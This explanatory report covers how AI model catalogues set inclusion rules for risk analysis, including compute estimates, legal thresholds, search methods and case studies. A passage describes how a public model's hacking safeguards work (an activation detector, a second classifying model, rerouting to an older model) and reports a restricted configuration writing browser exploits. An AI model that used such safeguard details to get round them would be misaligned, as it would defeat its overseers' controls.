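# Criteria for including AI models in catalogues for risk analysis

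## What AI model catalogues are and how they are used

An AI model catalogue is a maintained list of AI models, or of systems that run on them, that records the same facts for each entry. Publishers also call these lists databases, trackers, indexes or registers. The facts may be technical, such as a model's size and release date, or concern safety, such as whether the developer let outsiders test the model before launch. Research institutes, evaluators and regulators use catalogues to decide which models need scrutiny, compare the companies that make them and follow how risks change. Every catalogue has inclusion criteria, the stated conditions a model must meet to be listed, and these limit what users can learn from the data. For example, a list confined to the largest language models would leave out a small model that designs proteins, even if it were dangerous.

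### Models, products and the facts on record

Developers train a model by using software to adjust a large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well on a body of example data. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many developers do not publish the figure, so compilers estimate it. *Records*, part of the documentation for a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two estimates for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. The first is based on the hardware Meta used, about 1.72 million hours of processor time on chips that can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the total is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The second multiplies six by the number of parameters (70 billion) and the number of tokens,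 or word fragments, in the training data (2 trillion), which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within about 10%, but Llama 2 is unusually well documented. Epoch AI rates its records by confidence, and the margin of error ranges from a factor of three in either direction for the highest rating to a factor of 30 for the lowest.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Evaluators measure what a model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote in its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025 that the top score on CyBench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, had risen from 25 to 40 in about a year. Training compute and benchmark scores are the two usual ways to identify frontier models, which are among the most heavily trained or most capable models at the time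 of their release. The exact cutoff varies. The overview page of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released, while another page of the same documentation uses the top five.

Catalogues also record how people can access a model. Some developers offer access only through a website or a programming interface (API) and keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish the weights for download. A developer can shut down an API, but nobody can recall weights once copies exist. In a November 2025 update, the International AI Safety Report put the capabilities of open-weight models less than a year behind those of the leading closed models.

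A model is also different from a product. ChatGPT is a product built on GPT models, which other companies also use in their own products. The AI Agent Index (2025) catalogues 30 agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Five of them come from OpenAI, including ChatGPT, the browser ChatGPT Atlas and the coding tool Codex. Almost all 30 depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so counting them as models would make a few model families look like 30 independent systems. Products are still worth listing separately because an agent's risk depends on the tools it can use and on how long it runs without a human check, and a test of the underlying model does not measure either.

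### Why no catalogue lists every model

Epoch AI fairly describes its database as both the largest public one of its kind and "non-exhaustive". According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the database's rules, it held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and a later count gives 3,731. Researchers at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, found 1,131 AI tools in biology alone, nearly a third of the number of entries in Epoch AI's database for all fields and decades. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) traces those tools to 76 countries.

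Some models are missing because they have not been added yet. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage also depends on which documents survive. It is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin before 2010. The compilers took most of the 215 entries from before 2010 from textbooks and reviews instead of from a systematic search. Many entries are also incomplete, and Epoch AI has training compute figures for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%).

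Other models are missing because the public does not know about them. Delaney points out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. However carefully its compilers search the literature, a catalogue that relies on public sources will leave out these models while they are the most advanced in existence.

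### Four uses and the price of a mistake

Compilers can't include every model in a catalogue, so they need to know which errors they can tolerate. They may omit a model that belongs or include one that doesn't, and how serious each error is depends on how people use the catalogue.

One use of catalogues is to find models that need closer testing. An example is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND compiled with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It covers software that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, such as tools that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. The researchers assessed 57 of the 1,131 tools they found. They rated 13 of the 57 "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Zakaria recommends urgent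 evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) for the priority tools.

If the compilers wrongly leave a tool off such a list, it may go untested. The damage can be permanent, because over 60% of the tools in the most worrying group are open source and cannot be withdrawn, whatever is found later. A needless entry takes expert time from a tool that might have deserved it, but the waste is limited. With 57 tools under review, each takes up a little under 2% of the work. For this use, it therefore seems sensible to search widely and discard later. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the discarding went, however, because the index does not disclose which 57 tools it covers, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. An obvious argument for withholding the names is that a public ranking of dangerous tools would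 also help people looking for such a tool.

Other catalogues compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to tests for dangerous capabilities, and seven outside experts turn the evidence into letter grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that only five of the nine companies completed its survey. The missing answers matter because, as the institute concedes, outsiders often cannot tell a company that does little about safety from one that publishes little.

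A developer left out of a comparison avoids the pressure of a bad grade, and readers may take its absence for a clean record. For example, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Microsoft all have products in the AI Agent Index, but none has a grade from the institute. An unnecessary entry takes a lot of work to research, at 37 indicators per company, and can also mislead readers. The experts grade against absolute standards, so an extra company does not change the others' grades, but it does change how good their ranks look. Mistral, which has no grade from the previous edition, entered at the bottom of the table, so none of the other eight companies is last.

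Catalogues used to measure trends have different requirements. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their performance since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on hour-long software tasks rising from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and its charts plot only the best result to date. Omitting one record-setting model from such a chart is a serious error, because the advance then appears late or not at all. Including or omitting a dozen mediocre models does not change the chart.

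Adding models to a catalogue can change an average or percentage even when it leaves the highest score unchanged. Concordia AI's Risk Index scores models in four areas, and in the year before the 2025 report the highest recorded score rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control (the danger that a system escapes human direction). The report also finds that only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts in SciKnowEval, a biology benchmark. That share would fall if the catalogue added another twenty obscure models with weak safeguards, even if no developer had changed anything. Including unnecessary models can therefore distort a percentage as much as omitting relevant ones.

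Catalogues can also help in applying legal duties, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the Act covers foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report and notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

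The statutory definition determines who owes these duties. Officials can use a research catalogue only to identify models that may be covered, and compute estimates can be too imprecise to settle the question. If a database puts a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the Californian threshold, with its best grade of confidence, the true figure could be between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, which is below or above the threshold. If officials wrongly treat the model as exempt, the public gets no transparency report and the state may not learn of an incident. A developer whose model is wrongly treated as covered pays for compliance work that the law never required and has good grounds to object. Wrongly including a model does more harm here than in research, where a superfluous entry imposes nothing on the company.

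Legislators can also create gaps in legal lists. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, the lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before market launch generally fall outside those rules. A register that followed the Act would therefore omit some of the models risk analysts most want to know about.

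### Five catalogues compared

The catalogues below differ in size and in what counts as an entry. Only two list models in the general sense; the others list products, specialised tools and companies.

| Catalogue | Publisher | What it lists | Size and edition | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models database | Epoch AI | Machine-learning models since 1950 | 3,731 models; updated continually | Research on long-run trends |
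| AI Agent Index | Research team, hosted by MIT | Agent products | 30 products; 2025 edition | Documenting design and safety disclosure |
| Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools | RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Biological AI tools | 57 assessed out of 1,131 found | Choosing tools for deeper testing |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Models from leading developers | 15 developers at launch; version 2.0 since July 2026 | Tracking four kinds of severe risk |
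| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Companies | 9 companies; fourth edition, July 2026 | Grading safety practices |

Some of these catalogues are still being updated. In May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a report for the first quarter of 2026, and in July it announced the new version of the platform. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a successor to the Global Risk Index, which it intends to update continuously with the help of automated searches. Such updates are needed because new tools appear quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research.

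The catalogues in the table range from nine entries to several thousand, and a compiler's main choice is between a short list of current models and a long list that reaches back over decades. A short list leaves time to study each model in depth and to revise the entries as developers release new versions. A long list can show change over time, which a single snapshot cannot, but with a fixed staff it usually leaves less time for each entry. For the AI Agent Index, seven experts looked for 45 facts about each of 30 products and found public information for 83% of the 1,350 fields. Epoch AI has more than a hundred times as many entries and has a training cost for 6% of them. A publisher can add some history to a short list by repeating the exercise, though the record cannot reach back beyond the first edition. The Future of Life Institute, for example, kept 35 indicators from its previous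 edition so that readers could follow each company over time.

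## Finding candidate models and deciding what counts as one entry

A catalogue omits any model its compilers never found, even one that clearly meets the inclusion criteria, and readers can't tell whether the compilers missed it or rejected it. The compilers also have to decide what counts as one entry, because a developer may offer one model under two names or release it in several sizes. Counting these together or separately changes the totals and percentages that people calculate from the catalogue.

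### Two ways to search

Epoch AI's staff continuously monitor the news, releases from the main laboratories and benchmark results, and they add models as these appear. For earlier models, they searched literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers and datasets compiled by other researchers. They also take suggestions by email. The delay before a model is added ranges from days to months because some models are easier to find than others. A new GPT model appears in all of these sources almost at once, whereas a model from a little-known developer may have no press coverage and no score on a popular benchmark. A long delay matters most for models with open weights, because many people may have downloaded the model before it has an entry.

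Epoch AI says its coverage of recent models is probably worse in specialised fields, such as audio generation, than in language and vision. A small number of audio models in the database is therefore weak evidence that developers have built few.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) began their search for candidates for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by asking AI research assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the most significant agents then available, specifying that they should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". In one query they supplied the list they had so far and asked what was missing. The queries produced 95 candidates, which the team compared with the previous edition of the index, with a Princeton leaderboard of agents and with AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. They also consulted two experts on Chinese products. When they were unsure whether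 a product qualified, they researched it in full before deciding. Thirty products met the index's criteria for autonomy, impact and availability.

This method is quick, but a request for "significant" agents favours products that many people have written about. The three assistants probably draw on much the same web pages, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the list is complete. The team read documentation in English and Mandarin, which disadvantages products documented mainly in other languages.

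The search also had a fixed end date, and the index describes the market as of 31 December 2025. In their introduction, Staufer and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an agent that attracted much attention and concern in early 2026, but it isn't among their candidates. Name changes make such products harder to track. OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so a compiler who searched for only one of these names could miss it or list it twice.

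Other compilers should publish their whole candidate list, including the products they rejected, as the team did. GitHub Copilot's agent is on the team's list, so readers can see that the team considered it and rejected it because it only does coding. OpenClaw is not on the list, so readers can tell that the team never assessed it.

### Estimating what a search missed

Compilers can check how complete a search is by running a second one from different sources and counting the overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose a first search finds 95 qualifying products and a second finds 60, of which 48 (80%) were already on the list. If the first search also found 80% of all qualifying products, the true total is 95 divided by 0.8, or about 119. The two searches together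 found 107 (the original 95 plus 12 new ones), so about 12 are still missing.

This calculation assumes that a product found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Famous products break this assumption because almost any search finds them. They inflate the overlap and make the estimated total too low, so compilers should treat the result as a rough minimum. The second search is most useful if it uses a different kind of source. After a search of English-language news, for example, a compiler could go through Chinese app stores or the download counts on a site that hosts open weights. The new names are useful even without the calculation because they can show which kinds of products the first search missed. If eight of the 12 are Chinese, the compilers can look for more Chinese products next.

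Staufer and colleagues made several checks of this kind but don't report how many products each one added, so readers can't do the calculation for their index. Most of the more than 600 products in the directory might fail the index's tests, so the difference in size doesn't show that the team missed 500. Compilers should therefore apply the criteria to both lists before counting the overlap. The team also gave the companies on its list four weeks to correct their entries, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Asking for corrections can improve entries but is unlikely to reveal missing ones, because the team wrote only to the developers of products it had already chosen. The index also has a public feedback form, which everyone else can use.

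### Versions, products and companies

A developer often releases one model in several sizes and may also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. When a model has many related versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most training compute and adds others if they are notable in their own right. This works well for research on the growth of training compute, because the largest version shows how far the developer scaled up training. It works less well for research on misuse. For example, far more people can use the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which can run on a good laptop, than the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware.

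The AI Agent Index lists products. If a company offers both a ready-made agent and a tool for building custom agents for similar purposes, Staufer and colleagues combine them in one entry and describe the most capable agent a user could get from either. If the two products have different audiences, such as consumers and businesses, they list them separately. The rule affects the index's statistics. US companies account for 21 of the 30 entries, or 70%. If the team had merged OpenAI's five products into one entry, the figure would have been 17 of 26, or 65%.

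One product can have modes with very different levels of autonomy. The index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Ordinary conversation with a chat assistant is at level 1, but the same product's "deep research" mode can run at levels 3 to 5. A single score would be wrong for one of these modes, so the index gives a range.

The Future of Life Institute uses companies as its unit because most of its indicators concern things a company has only one of, such as a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. Some indicators are benchmark scores, which measure individual models. For these, the institute uses the results of each company's flagship model, so weaker safeguards on a smaller or older model don't affect the scores.

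A selection of companies also reflects the date it was made. The institute used the rankings from 11 April 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model at the top-ten frontier at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cutoff.

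These examples suggest choosing the unit by the level at which the facts in the catalogue can differ. Training compute belongs to a set of weights, permission to act without human approval belongs to a product, and a whistleblowing policy belongs to a company. Two releases from September 2026 are harder to classify because some facts about them belong to the weights and others to how people use them.

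### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one language model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations that it has vetted.

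The safeguards greatly affect what users can do. In one test, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no such result for Fable 5.1. When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help with hacking, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity flags the request, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead. These filters are triggered throughout the hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

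Anyone who tests Fable 5.1 may therefore be testing several models. In a behavioural audit of the complete system, Anthropic sent blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology and AI research to Claude Opus 5. Behaviour became slightly worse on several measures because the replacement models are less aligned (they follow their developer's intended values less reliably). The name "Mythos 5.1" is also ambiguous. The system card describes it as having no safeguards in one passage and "more permissive" ones in another. For the audit, Anthropic left on every filter except those for hacking.

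A catalogue of training compute or general capabilities should have one entry for the pair, with a separate record for each configuration. Two entries would count one training run twice, which could wrongly push another model off a list of the ten most heavily trained. One entry also makes sense for studying the theft of weights, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's filters.

A catalogue of what the public can use, or of how well safeguards work, should have separate entries for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A single hacking score would either far overstate what Fable 5.1 offers the public or far understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. The two entries should refer to each other so that anyone counting models can merge them. A catalogue of products might need a third entry for Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses, because it runs on Mythos 5.1 but is available to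 all of Anthropic's enterprise customers.

Compilers will probably need a standing rule for such pairs. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had split the previous generation the same way in June, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sharing an underlying model and Fable 5 passing riskier requests to Opus 4.8.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The result depends partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls what it remembers between turns. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for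 every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations.

Developers can also set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the low setting to 62.7% on the highest, while in the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7%. Some of the variation may be due to chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. That could help explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than on the low setting.

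Leaving out the harness has already misled readers. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% score without saying which harness produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared that score with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra got 62.7%, so the gain on the same harness is about 55 percentage points, not 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that Sol also scored higher with OpenAI's features, which let it retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

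Astra should have one entry with several test records, because both the weights and the access are the same in the two harnesses. The Next Web notes that any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, whereas Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in who can use them. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, but the higher score is more relevant for judging how dangerous a model could be, because someone trying to misuse it would presumably turn on every feature that helped. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows one way to present such data, plotting a model's results at different reasoning levels as connected points.

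A separate entry makes sense when someone builds a larger system around a model and other people can use it. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and other software for particular games, and the non-profit attributes these results to the model and its tools together. A catalogue of systems could list PRO-LONG with Astra separately, while a catalogue of models should keep the result as another record under Astra. ARC Prize makes a similar division by letting outside developers submit their systems to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported.

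### A minimum record for every entry

Whatever the unit, each entry needs enough information for a reader to tell exactly what the compilers listed and why. Seven fields are enough for a basic record.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact name, developer, earlier names and any other entry with the same weights | Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic; same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1 |
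| Release date | When each group of users gained access | Fable 5.1: September 2026 |
| Access | Internal use, vetted users, general public or open weights | Mythos 5.1: vetted users |
| Safeguards | What the developer blocks, what happens to blocked requests and when the compiler checked | Fable 5.1: on most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers flagged hacking requests |
| Test configuration | Harness, reasoning level, tools, safeguards on or off and number of runs | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: Standard harness, highest reasoning level, one run, 62.7% |
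| Source | Who ran the test, who published the result and a dated copy of the page | ARC Prize's results page for Astra |
| Reason for inclusion | The criterion that the entry met, and the date | DeepSeek in the AI Safety Index: kept for one more edition |

An empty safeguards field could mean that the developer has no safeguards or that the compiler found no information. Staufer and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing "None" when they have confirmed that something is absent and "None found" when they could find nothing public about it. Compilers should also date this field, because developers can change their filters without changing the weights. For instance, when Anthropic published its system card, it was still planning to give access to Mythos 5.1 to people in its cybersecurity vetting programme.

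A catalogue needs dated copies of its sources because published scores can change within hours, and two compilers who accurately copy the same page at different times can record different numbers. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score listed for a competitor's model, Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%.

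Recording why each entry was included lets readers apply a different rule to the same data. The AI Agent Index records the search volumes, company valuations and other figures it used to select products, so someone who prefers a stricter cutoff can remove entries without repeating the research. Recording the reason also prevents wrong inferences. Without the institute's note on DeepSeek, for example, a reader could reasonably assume that the company had a top-ten model in April 2026.

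## Setting thresholds for training compute and capability

Compilers have to decide which candidate models are large or capable enough to list. Training compute is the usual first test for general-purpose models because outsiders can often estimate it without access to the model. Capability is more relevant to risk analysis, but someone has to measure it first.

### Why compilers and regulators start with compute

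Developers have to reserve chips before training begins, so they know in advance roughly how much compute a model will take. The EU's AI Act relies on this. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission says it expects companies to estimate training compute before starting a large run. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Benchmarks cannot be used this early because there is no model to test yet.

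*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Cottier and Owen, Epoch AI, 2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for general capability because models trained with more compute have tended to score higher on benchmarks. The relationship is strongest among models of about the same age, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Published estimates of that improvement range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, or about 6 to 150 times over three years. If those rates held, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model that took 10^25 FLOP with between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This range is too wide to calculate a threshold from, but even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold would correspond to a quite different level of capability after three years.

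### Fixed and moving cutoffs

An absolute threshold is a fixed number. Epoch AI uses one for its "large-scale" subset, which contains models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

A relative threshold depends on other models. In Epoch AI's top-ten "frontier" subset, the cutoff is the training compute of the tenth-largest model at the time. An entry stays in the subset after larger models appear. Another relative rule is to list every model whose training compute is within a certain factor, such as ten, of the largest training run to date.

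| Rule | Cutoff | Type | How the cutoff changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's large-scale subset | At least 10^23 FLOP | Absolute | Only if Epoch AI redefines the subset |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Absolute | The Commission can adjust it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Absolute | The legislature can amend the Act |
| Epoch AI's frontier subset | Ten largest at release | Relative | Rises when a new model enters the top ten |
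| Distance from the largest run | For example, within a factor of ten | Relative | Rises when a developer sets a new record |

Compilers who adopt a legal threshold should record the date, because the number may change. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP and describes it as "currently under review". The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), also coordinated outside experts who wrote six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

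Absolute thresholds suit law because a company can check its own model against them. To apply a relative threshold such as a top-ten rule, it would need its competitors' figures, many of which are secret. A top-ten rule also excludes the eleventh-largest model even if it is almost as large as the tenth. Under a rule that includes only models within a factor of ten of the largest, one enormous training run can disqualify all the others. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much, a later model of Grok 4's size would no longer qualify, though it would be no less dangerous.

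The EU's rule combines a relative standard with a fixed compute threshold. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. Grok 4 used about 50 times that much, so a company whose model is only just above the threshold could have a good case that it isn't among the most advanced.

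According to the European Commission, the Act lets a company submit evidence that its model is less capable than the leading ones, and the model loses its classification if the Commission agrees. Evidence of safeguards is generally not enough, because safeguards reduce the risk without changing what the model can do. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. A catalogue that labels every model above 10^25 FLOP "systemic risk" could therefore apply that label to models the Commission has exempted.

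### How many models pass a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reports that two models exceeded the 10^23 FLOP threshold in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024. Another 94 had probably exceeded it by then but lacked confirmed figures. By May 2025, at least 324 models had likely done so. Model counts are rising in the same way at higher thresholds. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. Developers announced about two more a month during 2024, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 by June 2025. In October 2024, Epoch AI knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP, but xAI released one, Grok-3, in February 2025, nearly a year before SB 53 took effect.

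The compute used in the largest language model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run's compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. As training runs grow, a threshold that only the leading company can reach soon comes within reach of its competitors, and then of companies with much smaller budgets.

Cottier and Owen projected how many notable models would exceed each threshold in future years. They first estimated the largest training run in each year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then took the distribution of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, relative to the largest run, and adjusted it for the number of models they expected near the top. Finally, for each year, they drew a size from this distribution for every notable model they expected and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

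In one forecast's median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows from 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. This assumes that the most expensive hardware cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if spending levels off at $30 billion a cluster and few companies stay near the frontier, and rises to 528 if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and many companies compete. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would keep the number of models low only briefly, because models above it appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

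These are counts of new training runs. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so the two count as one model. A catalogue that lists each version separately would grow faster. The projections also cover only models that Epoch AI would class as notable and for which it could estimate compute. This makes little difference near the frontier, but only 84 of the 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP met both conditions. Cottier and Owen warn that the true number of models that far below the frontier could be four or more times their projection.

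Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives somewhat lower figures. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Cottier and Owen give no median for that date, but the midpoint between their figures for 2028 and 2030 would be about 150, just above the top of Kumar and Manning's range for 10^26. Both teams made their projections in spring 2025, so they had little data on models above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning counted only two publicly available that April.

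Relative thresholds capture a much steadier number of new models each year than fixed ones do. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, about 7 if the permitted distance is smaller, and 21 to 22 if it is larger. Cottier and Owen's median for the factor-of-ten rule is 11 in 2030, though their other scenarios give 3 and 56. A team that can study 15 models a year in depth could probably keep up with such a rule, but it couldn't keep up with a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for long.

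A growing list doesn't necessarily mean that a threshold is too low, however. Because training methods improve, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can be more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. If GPT-4's abilities justified scrutiny then, they still do when 200 models have them. Raising the threshold makes sense if its purpose is to track the most capable models or to keep the work manageable. If the purpose is to find every model that could help someone cause a certain kind of harm, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because models can reach the same capability with less compute.

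### Where compute misleads

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities with much less compute. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A trillion-parameter model, itself trained with 10^26 FLOP, generated the text. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the training data took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

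Whether the small model passes the EU threshold depends on which of these numbers count. The European Commission requires companies to include the compute spent on generating artificial training data, unless the data are public, but not the compute spent on training the model that generated the data. On that basis, the total is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge interprets the Commission's guidelines differently for distilled models and includes the compute used to create the original model. The total would then exceed 10^26 FLOP, over ten times the threshold. The two accounts may cover different cases, such as a company shrinking its own model and a company training on text from someone else's. A catalogue's compiler can avoid choosing between them by recording the small model's own compute and naming the model it learned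 from.

Training compute also doesn't account for how people use a model, such as how much reasoning they pay for. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 all came from the same weights, and so the same training compute. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ greatly in what a well-funded user could get from them.

Training compute can fail to predict capability even among one company's models, where one would expect it to predict best because the models share much of their data and methods. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, yet GPT-5 was the more capable model. A top-ten list by compute could have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 or even left GPT-5 out. This is a good reason not to use compute to rank models of similar size. It is a weaker objection to using compute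 as a coarse filter, because a model trained with a thousandth of the compute of its contemporaries is still unlikely to match them in general ability.

Compute thresholds are also hard to apply when developers keep training compute secret. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. To find models above 10^25 FLOP whose compute was undisclosed, it looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, which were all known to be above the threshold. It also searched two Chinese leaderboards for models that outperformed Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, which were just below the threshold.

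This is a sensible way to find candidates, but some of the resulting compute estimates are also based partly on benchmark scores. These estimates aren't independent evidence of capability, and they tend to be too high for distilled models that perform unusually well for their size. Compilers should therefore mark compute figures inferred from performance and exclude them from any study of how compute relates to performance.

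### Thresholds based on test scores

A capability threshold avoids these problems by using test results directly. Any one benchmark is a poor basis for a lasting threshold, since models eventually get nearly everything right and the scores stop separating them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

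1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.2, a model at 130 should score about 12% and a model at 150 about 88%. Models at 165 and 175 should both score over 99%, so their scores barely differ and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks to separate them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

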